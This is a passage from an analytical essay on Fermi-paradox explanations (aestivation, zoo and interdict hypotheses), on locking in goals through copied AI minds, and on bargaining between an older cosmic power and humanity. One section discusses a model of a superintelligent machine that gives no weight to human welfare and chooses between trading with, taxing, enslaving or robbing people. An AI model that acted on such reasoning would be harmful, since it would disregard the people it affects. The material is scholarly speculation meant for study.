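A civilisation could not use the full gain in practice, because near the minimum temperature, one the size of a supercluster would need about 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat of a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues describe a more realistic system that runs at a hundred-millionth of a degree, where an erasure takes about 270 million times less energy than it does today. Even this gain is far larger than any from conquest, since by their estimates a civilisation with ships at 99 per cent of light speed could gather about 70,000 times the mass of a single supercluster.

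The hypothesis requires that some civilisations matured long before ours and can spread widely, coordinate their members and defend their territory. At least some of them must choose to wait, and waiting must leave few visible traces. Sandberg and colleagues consider early arrival and wide expansion likely, but find it hard to judge whether civilisations can coordinate their members or defend their territory.

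A power that slept without leaving guards could wake to find that latecomers had taken its resources. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave machines on watch, both to prevent this and to stop its own members from waking early to use more than their share. The machines might enforce a ban on launching self-replicating probes for large-scale colonisation. A latecomer could then use its home system but might never get another.

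Waiting makes sense only if little of the stock is lost in the meantime. A typical star turns less than 0.1 per cent of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a power that can convert mass directly into energy loses little by letting it shine. Collisions between galaxies lose more mass, especially from the surrounding dark matter. A power that wanted to keep that too might steer galaxies to prevent collisions. One such manoeuvre, carried out over a billion years, would release as much power as 500 trillion Suns. We see nothing of the kind, which is evidence against sleepers that value every kind of mass, but not against those that want only ordinary matter.

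### Why waiting may gain nothing

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel argue that the hypothesis gets the physics wrong. The energy needed to erase information depends on the background temperature only if a civilisation has to release its heat into the background, and today it has better options.

To erase a bit, a civilisation has to move disorder, or entropy, out of its memory and into something else. Anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be will do. Take two identical blocks of matter at temperatures T₁ and T₂, each with heat capacity C, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. An ideal engine between the blocks can use the difference to erase bits until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

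N = (C / k ln 2) × ln[(T₁ + T₂)² / 4T₁T₂].

If the blocks start at 400 and 100 degrees above absolute zero, the second logarithm is 0.45. The background temperature does not appear in the formula, so the blocks can power the same number of erasures now as in a trillion years.

Stars, planets and gas throughout the universe differ widely in temperature. According to Bennett and colleagues, a power gains nothing by waiting while it can still claim more matter or use up differences within the matter it has. Even after using up the differences in some of its matter, it could build containers to trap background radiation at different times and exploit the temperature differences between the containers. It would have to wait for the background to cool only when it had no matter left to claim.

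This objection removes the main reason for leaving stars alone. When starlight escapes into cold space, a temperature difference that a civilisation could have used is lost. A power that wanted to compute as much as possible would have reason to stop this loss today, and we would probably notice if it did so on a large scale. But the objection strengthens the case for claiming territory early, since even lifeless matter at a uniform temperature is useful for building containers. Bennett and colleagues caution that both sides use a simplified model of the background and that a more realistic one might undermine both arguments.

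### Zoos, interdicts and shared rules

Writers had imagined older civilisations leaving younger ones alone long before anyone proposed aestivation. Olaf Stapledon described the idea in his 1937 novel *Star Maker*, according to *Life Elsewhere?*, a 2024 post on the blog Centauri Dreams. In 1973 the astronomer John Ball named it the zoo hypothesis. He suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere but has set our region aside as a wilderness area or zoo. Martyn Fogg proposed the similar interdict hypothesis in 1987. According to *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), both hypotheses rely on advanced civilisations all following a policy of avoiding contact with newcomers, and neither makes predictions we can really test if those civilisations are powerful enough to hide.

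A power that already rules our region could be deliberately keeping silent, as in the zoo hypothesis. That hypothesis usually involves many independent civilisations, though, and the policy of silence fails if any one of them sends us a message. Barlow points out that some of the usual objections lose their force if we live in a single civilisation's zone, because no other civilisation has to agree to the policy.

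Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) discusses the objection that anyone guarding a preserve might have to shoot at grabby intruders, who might shoot back. A long war over many star systems would be hard to hide from the species inside the preserve.

### A first civilisation with time to set the rules

Thomas Hair argued in 2011 that a galaxy could acquire a single set of rules if its first civilisation had long enough on its own. He assumed that the dates when civilisations arise follow a bell curve. The earliest dates lie in the thin tail, where arrivals are far apart. The first civilisation might therefore be alone for up to 300 million years, long enough for light to cross the Milky Way about 3,000 times. It would be present when others appeared and could teach them its rules, which they could pass on to later arrivals.

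Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objects that Hair's analysis includes when civilisations arise but not where. Forgan ran Hair's model 10,000 times and found that the first civilisation was sometimes alone for as long as 2 billion years. He then placed each civilisation at random in a ring between about 23,000 and 29,000 light years from the centre of the galaxy, and calculated for each pair of successive arrivals

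H = c²t² − d²,

where c is the speed of light, t is the time between the arrivals and d is the distance between their homes. If H is negative, the later civilisation matures before any signal from the earlier one can reach it. With homes 30,000 light years apart, a gap of 100,000 years leaves plenty of time for a signal, but a gap of 10,000 years does not.

In the ring model, H kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain that passed rules from each civilisation to the next broke repeatedly. Forgan then ran more detailed simulations of billions of stars whose ages and compositions followed those in the Milky Way. When complex life needed rare conditions, civilisations sometimes arose hundreds of millions of years apart, but at least one link still broke in all 30 runs. When the conditions were less strict, civilisations arose so close together in time that the chain never really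 formed.

The reported values of H suggest that these simulations may break too many links. Forgan gives an H of about 2,000 square kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years) for early civilisations that can signal for some 50 million years before the next one can listen. By his formula, an H of 2,000 means a gap of only about 150,000 years, and a gap of 50 million years would give an H above 200 million. If the calculation used too low a speed for light, it would have treated many civilisations as cut off when a signal could have reached them.

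A broken link also matters less if the first civilisation still exists, because it can contact a newcomer itself even if the newcomer's immediate predecessor could not. Forgan accepts that a very long-lived early civilisation could repair the chain this way, but considers such a civilisation improbable.

### One club or several cliques

Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, went on to count how many separate groups would form. The simulation places civilisations in a thicker and wider ring, between about 20,000 and 33,000 light years from the galactic centre, and gives each an arrival date and a lifetime. The first to arrive leads a group. A later civilisation joins if the leader's signals can reach it in time and their lifetimes allow them to communicate. The earliest civilisation left over leads a second group, and so on until every civilisation belongs to a group.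 Forgan ran the simulation 30 times for each set of assumptions.

| Typical lifetime | Spread of arrival dates (standard deviation) | Groups that form |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 100 million years, with up to 300 civilisations | One for each civilisation |
| 100,000 years | 1 million years, with more than 1,000 civilisations | About three |
| Much longer than 1 million years for every civilisation | Short, so that all arrive close together | Possibly a single one |

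With 500 civilisations, a single group formed only if civilisations lasted more than about 250,000 years on average. Forgan thinks so many are unlikely to arise close together in time, because some process would have to synchronise evolution across the galaxy. Known candidates, such as gamma-ray bursts, could affect only part of it. He therefore expects several groups with different customs. They might later merge, agree to differ or fight. If the galaxy has a single policy of leaving us alone, he thinks some groups probably imposed it on others.

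Forgan also concludes that a single ancient, long-lived civilisation would fail to unite the galaxy. This is hard to accept, because light crosses his whole ring in about 65,000 years. If the first civilisation survived and kept signalling, only civilisations that arose within 65,000 years of it could mature without hearing from it. His test gave civilisations a short average lifetime with a large spread, so it didn't ensure that the first civilisation was the one that survived.

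Within one galaxy, the time signals take to travel matters mainly if civilisations die out quickly or arise almost together. An early power with a lead of many millions of years has time to send both messages and ships throughout the galaxy. Across billions of light years, travel time matters much more, because new civilisations can arise and expand before any message reaches them.

### Are others hiding, or absent?

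Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) argue in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?* that only two explanations remain plausible for why we see no sign of other technological civilisations: they are extremely rare in our galaxy, or they are deliberately hiding from us.

If civilisations are common, the zoo hypothesis requires all of them to have left Earth alone since the first began to spread, perhaps for billions of years. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) describes two replies to this problem. Ronald Bracewell suggested that a single early civilisation could set the rules for everyone that followed. Amri Wandel suggested that aliens may take an interest only in technological species, so they would have needed to hide for a few thousand years at most. Wandel's reply shortens the period of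 hiding but does not explain why nobody settled on Earth before humans evolved.

Hiding would also be difficult. Large industries give off waste heat, though a quiet power would avoid most of this by building little. A galaxy with many civilisations should have many more inhabited planets, which our telescopes might find. The power could not hide these planets without interfering with the life it was leaving alone, but we could not conclude from the planets alone that anyone ruled them.

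The two astronomers disagree about which explanation is right. In Universe Today's *After all of This Time Searching for Aliens*, Crawford says that aliens probably don't exist, while Schulze-Makuch favours the zoo and has bet him a bottle of whiskey that proof may come within 15 years. Schulze-Makuch doubts that we are that rare. He also points to reports of unidentified objects in the sky, but admits that they can't support a scientific argument. Crawford (2026) replies in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that nothing connects such reports to alien technology. Schulze-Makuch's doubt about our rarity is also a weak argument, because we would find ourselves on a planet with a civilisation however few there were.

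Crawford now thinks that the zoo hypothesis fits badly with a crowded galaxy, because many civilisations would not all obey the same rules. He therefore expects technological life to be rare. This is a good argument against a zoo maintained by a treaty among independent equals, but a weaker one against a zoo maintained by one old power that can stop others from becoming strong enough to disobey.

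Crawford proposes looking for hidden civilisations by their dust. Any species that mines asteroids or abandons large structures in space will produce tiny fragments of unusual alloys. Light from its star pushes the smallest ones into interstellar space, and some would eventually drift into the Solar System, even if a quarantine kept ships away. He suggests searching for them in the soil of the Moon and planets. The Moon has collected dust for billions of years, so its soil could hold traces of civilisations that died long ago.

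On the most optimistic assumptions, with one new technological species arising each year, Crawford calculates that about 10 billion have existed in the galaxy's history. If we searched thoroughly and found no fragments, it would be hard to believe that so many spacefaring species had existed. We would learn much less about a quiet power that built little itself and stopped everyone else before they could mine asteroids, because hardly anyone would have produced the dust.

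### Copying goals without errors

If a quiet power rules here today, it must have kept the same basic policy for as long as it has held the galaxy. Human institutions rarely keep their aims for more than a few centuries, because people die, their successors have different values, and each generation reads old rules in its own way. The case that goals could last for billions of years depends on advanced AI, which could store goals digitally and help run an institution that never has to replace its members.

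A civilisation can protect goals stored digitally by keeping many copies and correcting any that differ. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. The civilisation keeps nine copies and once a year resets every bit to the value that most copies have. A bit is lost only if at least five copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸. Even for a plan with a quadrillion bits, the chance of any uncorrected error in 10 billion years is about 0.1 per cent.

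The civilisation should keep the copies far apart so that they don't all fail together. Sandberg and colleagues cite a result that slowly adding backups can give a system a real chance of lasting forever. Suppose that each archive has a one in ten chance of being destroyed in any century, and that the civilisation uses the surviving archives to replace all losses at the end of the century. If it starts with one archive and has at least 1 + 2 log₁₀ t of them in century t, it needs three by the tenth century and 15 by the ten-millionth, a billion years later. The chance that at least one archive always survives is at least 84 per cent, and most of the risk is in the first few centuries.

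Both calculations assume that failures are independent. A disaster that reached every archive, or someone who deliberately changed them all, would defeat the system. Spreading across many galaxies makes a shared disaster much less likely, but it doesn't stop settlers from coming to disagree with the founders.

### Keeping the meaning of a plan

A perfect copy of an instruction is no use if its readers come to understand it differently. An AI's goals may be mixed up with everything else it has learned, so learning something new could change them. If its goals were separate, engineers could store them in a file and let the AI learn without changing them.

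A power could instead store a complete copy of the AI that first understood the plan, which would not drift while in storage. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests reloading this copy from time to time to check whether its successors still have the same aims, and compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

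This answers much of the worry about gradual drift, but the original has to understand a case before it can judge it. After a million years, its successors might use ideas that the original would need a long time to learn, and learning them could change its views. The successors would also choose what to show it. A power could reduce these problems by reloading many copies and giving each different teachers, though it would still have to decide what to do when the copies disagreed.

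A stricter power might forbid any thinking that could change its goals, including much of philosophy. While it was still developing, this ban could make it fall behind its rivals or harm itself, because using a new technology safely often means answering philosophical questions about it. The ban would do less harm to a power that had already reached the limits of technology, and Sandberg and colleagues think a million years of development should be enough to reach them.

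Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Copying and error correction provide a stronger argument that goals could be stored intact. But nobody has tested whether a large society could keep interpreting those goals in the same way, and we can infer little about a society of copied minds from human ones.

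### Splinter groups

With enough settlements, some would abandon the plan even if each were very reliable. If a power settled all 762 million galaxies within reach of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes, and each galaxy's settlement had only a one in a million chance of ever abandoning the plan, about 760 would do so.

A defector surrounded by loyal neighbours might cause little trouble, because the neighbours could stop its ships at their borders. A defector at the edge of the territory would be harder to contain. If its ships left at the highest possible speed, nobody could catch them. The founders could prevent most such escapes by sending loyal probes directly to every reachable galaxy at the start, so that defectors would find their destinations occupied.

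A settlement that is supposed to leave its stars unused can gain a great deal by breaking the rule, even a billion years later, while one that already uses all its resources has less to gain. Quiet and sleeping powers therefore need stronger internal control than grabby ones, even though they have smaller settlements to watch.

A defection could help or harm latecomers. Rebels might let a young species expand as an ally, or they might take its planet for the resources that the old power had left alone. An observer on that planet couldn't tell in advance which would happen.

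### Meeting an equal

The plan is also at risk when a power meets another equally advanced one. Sandberg and colleagues expect the two to be almost evenly matched where they meet, even if one is larger overall, because each can get help only from places that have had time to hear about the meeting and respond. At first, that region is about the same size on both sides. The powers could fight, keep to a border, or join together if their aims were compatible.

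Sleeping powers have a reason to avoid war, since it uses up the resources they are saving. Each could also threaten to destroy its own stock if invaded, leaving an attacker with nothing to gain. The threat would not deter a power that wanted the stock destroyed. For example, a power might accept heavy losses to stop another that planned to create great suffering.

A peaceful meeting can change a plan as well. Two powers that join have to agree on common rules, and a power that shares a border may have to put garrisons and industry in places it had meant to leave untouched. The planets near the border would probably lose their freedom first, while news of the meeting might not reach the interior for hundreds of millions of years.

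Once cosmic expansion had isolated each group of galaxies, no equal power could arrive from outside, and no loyal neighbour could come to put down a revolt. Whether any plan still in force lasted would then depend entirely on those living under it.

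## When would a stronger, older power agree to share?

A stronger power has a reason to share if it would lose more by refusing than by sharing. Once it has met a latecomer and the two can exchange messages, the outcome depends mostly on what each would get without a deal. A latecomer that can neither win a war nor inflict serious losses in one has to hope that the power needs something from it or cares what happens to it.

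### Dividing one region

Suppose an early power and a latecomer want the same region and will fight if they can't agree. The latecomer would have a 10 per cent chance of winning, and the war would destroy 30 per cent of the region whoever won. The latecomer's expected share is a tenth of the remaining 70 per cent, or 7 per cent of the region, and the early power's is 63 per cent. These two figures are the disagreement point.

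A deal saves the 30 per cent that the war would destroy, so both sides do better than they would by fighting if the latecomer gets between 7 and 37 per cent. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows that rational sides have such a bargaining range whenever they can divide the prize, neither likes to gamble, and fighting causes losses. In his example, two people can either split $100 or fight over it. A fight costs each of them $20 and gives them even chances of winning the money, so it is worth $30 on average to each. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each at least $31.

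The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, selects one split from the range. It is the split that makes

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the deal to the two sides and d₁ and d₂ are the values of having no deal. If both sides have linear goals, so that twice the territory is worth twice as much, each gets its disagreement value plus half of what the deal saves. If the latecomer would win with probability p and the war would destroy a fraction D of the region, the latecomer gets

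p(1 − D) + D/2.

| Latecomer's chance of winning | Part of the region that war destroys | Latecomer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 22% |
| 10% | 99% | 49.6% |
| None | 30% | 15% |
| None | None | Nothing |

The latecomer gains so much from war's destructiveness because the early power has more to lose. When war destroys 30 per cent of the region, the early power loses 27 of its expected 90 points, while the latecomer loses 3 of its expected 10.

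*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay on bargaining between groups with different values, suggests that each side would probably get a share roughly equal to its chance of winning. This would give the latecomer 10 per cent, but that is the middle of the range only if both sides would lose equally from a war. The latecomer could get little more than 7 per cent if the early power can make a single final offer and refuse to negotiate, because the latecomer gains by accepting anything above that. The Nash solution of 22 per cent assumes that neither side has this advantage, so it is probably optimistic for a civilisation in our position.

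A latecomer that already holds territory may have to give some of it up, depending on how much it could destroy in a war. Luke Perrin gives an example in a comment on *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story on the blog Slate Star Codex about a new machine intelligence that expects to meet an older one. Suppose the early power holds 90 galaxies, the latecomer holds 10, and the early power is sure to win a war. If the latecomer could destroy 99 per cent of everything on both sides before it lost, the Nash bargaining solution would be a nearly even split, and the early power would hand over about 40 galaxies. If the latecomer could destroy only its own ten, it would give up five and keep five. If it could not destroy anything quickly, it would lose all ten.

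### Goals that a limited share can satisfy

Resource-satiable goals can mostly be met with limited resources, so further resources add little. Suppose a power's utility, a measure of how well an outcome meets its goals, is the square root of its share of territory. Quadrupling its share then only doubles its utility.

If both sides fall back on nothing, perhaps because war would destroy the whole region, an early power with this utility does badly against a latecomer with linear goals. When the early power keeps a share x, the Nash solution maximises

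√x × (1 − x),

which is greatest at x = 1/3. The early power keeps a third and the latecomer gets two thirds. If the latecomer has the square-root utility and the early power has linear goals, the latecomer gets only a third. The side with satiable goals does worse because it has more to fear from a breakdown. It would rather have a certain 30 per cent of the region than an even chance of all of it, while a side with linear goals would take the gamble.

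The effect is smaller when the early power's alternative to sharing is a war it will probably win. The last column below uses the war in which the latecomer has a 10 per cent chance of winning and 30 per cent of the region is lost.

| Early power's utility | Latecomer's utility | Latecomer's share if both fall back on nothing | Latecomer's share if both fall back on war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 50% | 22% |
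| Square root | Linear | 67% | 26% |
| Linear | Square root | 33% | 14% |
| Square root | Square root | 50% | 18% |

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) writes that human goals seem quite satiable, because we would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. The two options are equally good for someone whose utility is linear in the number of galaxies, but if utility grows with the square root of that number, the certain galaxy is ten times better. Satiable goals make us easy to satisfy, but also weak negotiators against a power that always wants more. But Bostrom thinks older powers may care more about how cooperative a newcomer is than about what it wants, and that satiable goals make a newcomer more cooperative.

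A power with easily satisfied goals could share and lose almost nothing. If its utility from x galaxies is x/(x + 1), one galaxy gives it half of its maximum possible utility, and 99 galaxies give it 99 per cent. With a million galaxies, it could give away half of them and lose only a millionth of its utility. It would have almost no reason to fight us, but if we couldn't hurt it, it would also have no selfish reason to give us anything.

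An early power might have linear goals even if its founders did not, because once it has met all the goals that can be fully met, only those that more resources would still advance remain. In another comment on the story, a reader called aphyer notes that a machine with linear goals would prefer a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half. It would still choose a deal over a very destructive war, but any way of winning with little loss would tempt it.

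### What a latecomer could offer

Two sides that want different things can both get most of what they want. Suppose the early power values all the living planets in a region at 10 points and everything else there at 90, while the latecomer values the planets at 90 and everything else at 10. If war has the same odds and losses as before, it is worth 63 points to the early power and 7 to the latecomer. The Nash solution gives the latecomer the living planets and the early power everything else, so each gets 90 points. If both wanted the same things, the latecomer would get 22 points.

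Having different goals from the early power helps even a latecomer that is sure to lose, as long as conquest involves some loss for the winner. If war would destroy 10 per cent of the region, the latecomer would get half of the living planets, which are worth 45 points to it. An early power with the same goals as the latecomer would leave it only 5 points. If conquest involves no loss, the early power takes the living planets too, however little it values them.

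Goals that both sides share can also support a deal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers groups that have both common and private goals. Suppose a galaxy is worth 1 to its owner if used for a private goal, and 0.6 to each side if used for a common one. Neither side would give a galaxy to the common goal on its own, but if each contributes one, both get 1.2. By offering all ten of its galaxies, a latecomer could persuade a much larger power to contribute up to 15. Forethought expects the gains to be greatest when many groups share power, but a lone latecomer would face a single larger power.

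A latecomer may also have something to trade, such as knowledge. If that knowledge is worth 4 per cent of the region to the early power, and the power can't get it any other way, splitting the gain equally would give the latecomer 2 per cent of the region without any threat. In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) argues that even very unequal civilisations could gain from trade through comparative advantage. Under this principle, both sides gain if each specialises in what it gives up least to make, even if one is better at making everything.

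Comparative advantage makes trade better than leaving each other alone, but not necessarily better than conquest. Suppose we can make one unit of goods with the Sun's energy and the early power could make a thousand. If conquest used no resources, the power would have to value our goods at least a thousand times as highly as its own to prefer buying them. Our history and the results of our planet's evolution might be that valuable, because the power cannot make them itself. But it might be able to copy them, and then it would need to pay us at most once.

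Allies improve a latecomer's prospects if bargaining fails. If help from a third civilisation raised the latecomer's chance of winning from 10 to 30 per cent, its share of the region would rise from 22 to 36 per cent, though the ally would probably want some of this.

The possibility of a third party that neither side has seen could also discourage an attack. Korhonen suggests that witnesses to an unprovoked attack might see the attacker as a danger to themselves. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, calculates how much a possible third party weakens the case for striking first. In one example, a civilisation faces a neighbour that is certain to attack it. If nobody else acts, it can expect to survive for 2.63 of three periods by striking first and 1.91 by doing nothing. But if the chance that an unseen party acts is above 44.5 per cent, doing nothing can be better, depending on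 what the civilisation believes that party would do. Over about 200 periods, the threshold falls to 4 per cent.

An unseen party might also help the attacker, so Dam does not conclude that striking first is a mistake. Possible witnesses therefore give a cautious power a reason to hesitate before attacking, but not to hand over territory.

An older power that cares about a latecomer's welfare might share even if the latecomer has no leverage. Suppose each one's utility is the square root of its resources, and the older power gives the latecomer's utility a tenth of the weight it gives its own. It would do best to give away about 1 per cent of the region. If both utilities were linear in resources, it would give away nothing, because it would value every galaxy more in its own hands. Bostrom mentions that older powers might care about the welfare of beings in places they don't control, but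 nobody can say how likely this is.

### Trade or theft

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a bargain between very unequal parties. A superintelligent machine that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc that humans own, and can either buy or steal it. Stealing is cheaper, so the machine trades only if something makes theft costly.

Humans do best when they can punish the machine. It then buys the zinc instead of stealing it, provided that humans would lose less by punishing a theft than by ignoring it. Thompson next assumes that the machine is too strong to punish but has rivals. If people can move to a rival's territory, the machine takes less so that they will stay. If they have nowhere to go, it may still prefer taxing them to taking everything, because people who lose everything stop producing much.

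Let S be what the machine gets by taking everything once, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets in each period from a tax. If it values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, it prefers the tax when

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, taxing people forever is worth at least as much to the machine as taking everything if δ is at least two thirds. If δ is 0.9, taxing them forever is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190.

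Thompson also considers a machine that has only one chance to steal. People can respond by producing no more than they need to live on, which leaves little to take. A machine that is patient enough will pay them in advance to produce more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the machine nor leave, and the machine is impatient.

This model is too optimistic about what an early power would do. It assumes that the stronger side needs the weaker side's work, but an early power would probably want our matter and energy, which we can't withhold by refusing to work. Suppose it could remove us and use its own machines to earn 60 per period from our star. Then s would be 60 instead of 10, and theft would yield more than a tax of 40, however patient the power was. A more patient power would have even more reason to steal, because it would value the later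 periods more.

Taxation is also a poor way of sharing. Thompson accepts that the same model covers slavery, with the machine keeping its slaves healthy because it wants what they produce. People who can move to a rival power might do better, but only if at least two early powers are within reach and want them.

### Why a deal might fail

Rational sides sometimes fight even though a deal would leave both better off. Fearon's two main explanations are that each side has private information and that neither can make binding promises. He finds a third explanation, that some prizes are impossible to divide, less convincing.

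Each side knows things about its own strength that it has reasons to hide or exaggerate. Suppose the latecomer thinks that it would win with probability a, and the early power thinks that it would win with probability b. A deal that both prefer to war exists only if

(a + b)(1 − D) < 1.

If war destroys 30 per cent of the region, there is no such deal when the early power is 95 per cent sure of winning and the latecomer thinks the odds are even. The latecomer can't correct the mistake by saying how strong it is, because a weak latecomer would say the same. It could prove its strength by showing its weapons, but then the early power could prepare for them. Fearon gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russia's leaders were almost certain of victory, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan could not explain its confidence without giving away its plans.

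Distance makes an attacker more likely to misjudge its target's strength. Korhonen calculates that if our galaxy had 100,000 evenly spaced civilisations, neighbours would be about 430 light years apart. Even if an attacker travelled at nearly light speed, its information about the target would be almost 900 years old when it arrived. It might also have misread what it saw. A sixteenth-century captain who saw only the sailing boats at a modern seaside resort might conclude that modern ships were no threat to his warship.

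Even when both sides know each other's strength, they may fight because the latecomer can't bind itself to keep its promises once it has grown stronger. Suppose a region produces one unit of value per period, and each side values the next period at 90 per cent of the present one. The whole future is worth 10 units. The early power would lose 2 units by fighting. If it attacks now, it wins with probability 0.9, so war is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If it waits one period, the latecomer will have grown enough to make the odds even, and war will be worth only 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. The latecomer can then demand terms that leave the early power with 3. Even if the latecomer gives up everything in the first period, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the early power, which is less than 7, so it attacks.

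Both sides would prefer a permanent split that gave the latecomer a quarter of the region and left the early power 7.5. But nothing would hold the latecomer to that split once it had grown. The early power attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the latecomer to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to states on Earth when one of them is about to develop superintelligence.

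A latecomer may grow much stronger in the time it takes to exchange messages with the early power. If the early power's capital is 1,000 light years away, an offer and its reply take 2,000 years, while the latecomer might need only decades to build a swarm of solar collectors. The early power would have to offer terms from its capital to a civilisation it had never seen, or let a nearby garrison negotiate.

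A growing latecomer could make its promises more believable by limiting its own strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain too, which Fearon interprets as a way to avoid preventive war. A latecomer could accept inspections, a limit on its industry or a garrison in its home system. These measures would reassure the early power but reduce the latecomer's leverage, so the latecomer would have to trust the early power to keep the agreement.

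Handing over territory can change the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. An early power might refuse to give us even one galaxy if we could build a fleet there. Fearon finds that this problem leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer changes the balance sharply. An early power could avoid such a sharp change by handing over a galaxy a few stars at a time.

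Two powers could easily divide a region with billions of stars, but not supreme control over it, because only one side can have the final say. A power that wanted to ban some practice everywhere would also not be satisfied with banning it in nine tenths of the region. A lottery could in principle settle such disputes, as long as the loser accepted the result instead of fighting. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Because a lottery depends on the loser keeping to the agreement, Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that disputes over indivisible prizes are really problems of commitment.

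### Threats that invite a first strike

A threat to destroy the region could win a weak latecomer almost half of it, but it also gives the early power a reason to attack before the weapons are ready. Suppose the latecomer can't win a war but could destroy a fraction D of the region, and a surprise strike would disarm it with probability q. If the strike itself costs nothing and the early power has linear goals, it expects to lose (1 − q)D by striking. It will therefore strike if the latecomer demands a share larger than

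(1 − q)D.

A latecomer whose weapons could destroy 99 per cent of the region can safely demand about half of it only if a strike by the older power would fail at least half the time. If the strike would succeed nine times in ten, the latecomer can safely demand at most about 10 per cent.

According to Korhonen, an attacker can escape punishment only if it finds all the important targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoids an attack by some other civilisation. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, its chance of escaping is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. With this value for q, a latecomer that could destroy 99 per cent of the region could demand up to 18 per cent. If the attacker is only 90 per cent sure of each, the limit rises to 34 per cent. These percentages are illustrative and would be far too hopeful for humanity today, because we could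 not strike back at all and so could safely demand almost nothing.

Survivors make it harder to disarm a civilisation permanently. If 5,000 people survived an attack and their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, they would reach 7 billion after about 1,400 years. Korhonen gives a little over 700 years, which would require growth of about 2 per cent a year. An attacker could leave machines behind to hunt for survivors, but the attack would then require more resources.

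A latecomer needs less leverage to prevent an attack than to win new territory. Korhonen suggests, based on the history of nuclear weapons, that threatening to destroy between 1 and 10 per cent of what an attacker has may be enough to deter it. Under the formula above, a threat to destroy 10 per cent could never safely win more than 10 per cent, even if no strike could disarm the latecomer. If we only wanted to keep the Solar System, a small, well-hidden force would be safer than a large arsenal that the early power could see us building.

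The machine in *The Demiurge's Older Brother* thinks it could spend thousands of years building a terrifying arsenal and use it to negotiate its surrender, but it instead bargains immediately with a simulation of the older machine. If a real latecomer started building such an arsenal, an older power that found out could attack before it was finished. One commenter argues that no sane machine would let a rival keep growing if it knew the rival had promised to harm it as much as possible.

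The latecomer might also be tempted to strike first. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the latecomer would win with probability 0.4 if it attacked first, but only 0.05 if it waited for the early power to attack. If the two sides' combined losses from war were worth less than 35 per cent of the region, no split would keep both from attacking. Weapons that could survive an attack but not win a war would be safer for both, because they would not make striking first more attractive.

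The early power also has to believe the threat. Once a latecomer has lost, it gains nothing by ruining the region, so it might have to let machines retaliate automatically. A fault in those machines could destroy the region both sides wanted.

A latecomer with no weapons avoids these dangers. Korhonen argues that destroying a civilisation that could never be a threat would not make the attacker any safer. Being harmless might protect us from a power that fears us, but not from one that wants our star.

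### When humanity would get a share

A stronger power would have a reason to give us a share if at least one of these conditions held:

- We had a real chance of winning a war, alone or with allies.
- A war would destroy much of what the power wanted, and it could not reliably disarm us first.
- The power wanted different things from us, and taking our part by force would cost it something.
- We could supply something valuable that it could not make, copy or seize.
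- Its goals were satiable, and it gave our interests at least a little weight.

If contact came now, we could not meet either of the first two conditions without help, so our share would depend on what the power wanted and whether it cared about us. Any agreement would also have to last, which would be likely only if:

- Both sides had similar views of who would win a war, even though their information was old.
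- Our strength grew slowly compared with the time messages took, or we accepted limits on it that the power could check.
- Neither side could gain much by striking first.
- Breaking the agreement would stay costly for the early power, including for its settlers near us, or the power would keep its word even if it had nothing to lose by breaking it.

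## Could a bargain hold between civilisations that have not yet met?

A latecomer's bargaining position is worst once both sides know who would win a war. Before they meet, neither knows which is stronger, so both might gain from a promise that the stronger will treat the weaker well. Because they cannot communicate, they would need an acausal bargain, in which each side works out what the other would agree to and acts on it.

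Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* imagines such a bargain. More than two billion years ago, a newly woken superintelligent machine offers to surrender to a simulation of the older machine it fears. The simulated machine replies that it was also frightened when it woke, because it could not know that it was the oldest. The two agree on rules for all such machines.

In the last scene, set in 2114, a man asks a machine on Earth why aliens never came here. The machine says it is the reason, although it is only 60 years old. Older machines had promised to spare any species that might one day build a machine like themselves, so they left Earth alone.

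### The argument in steps

1. A new power cannot rule out that a stronger one already exists.
2. Any stronger power faced the same doubt when it was new.
3. At that time, each would have gained from a rule that protects the weaker side.
4. Each can work out that others would reason in the same way, so they can settle on a rule without communicating.
5. Each commits to following the rule towards anyone who has made the same commitment.
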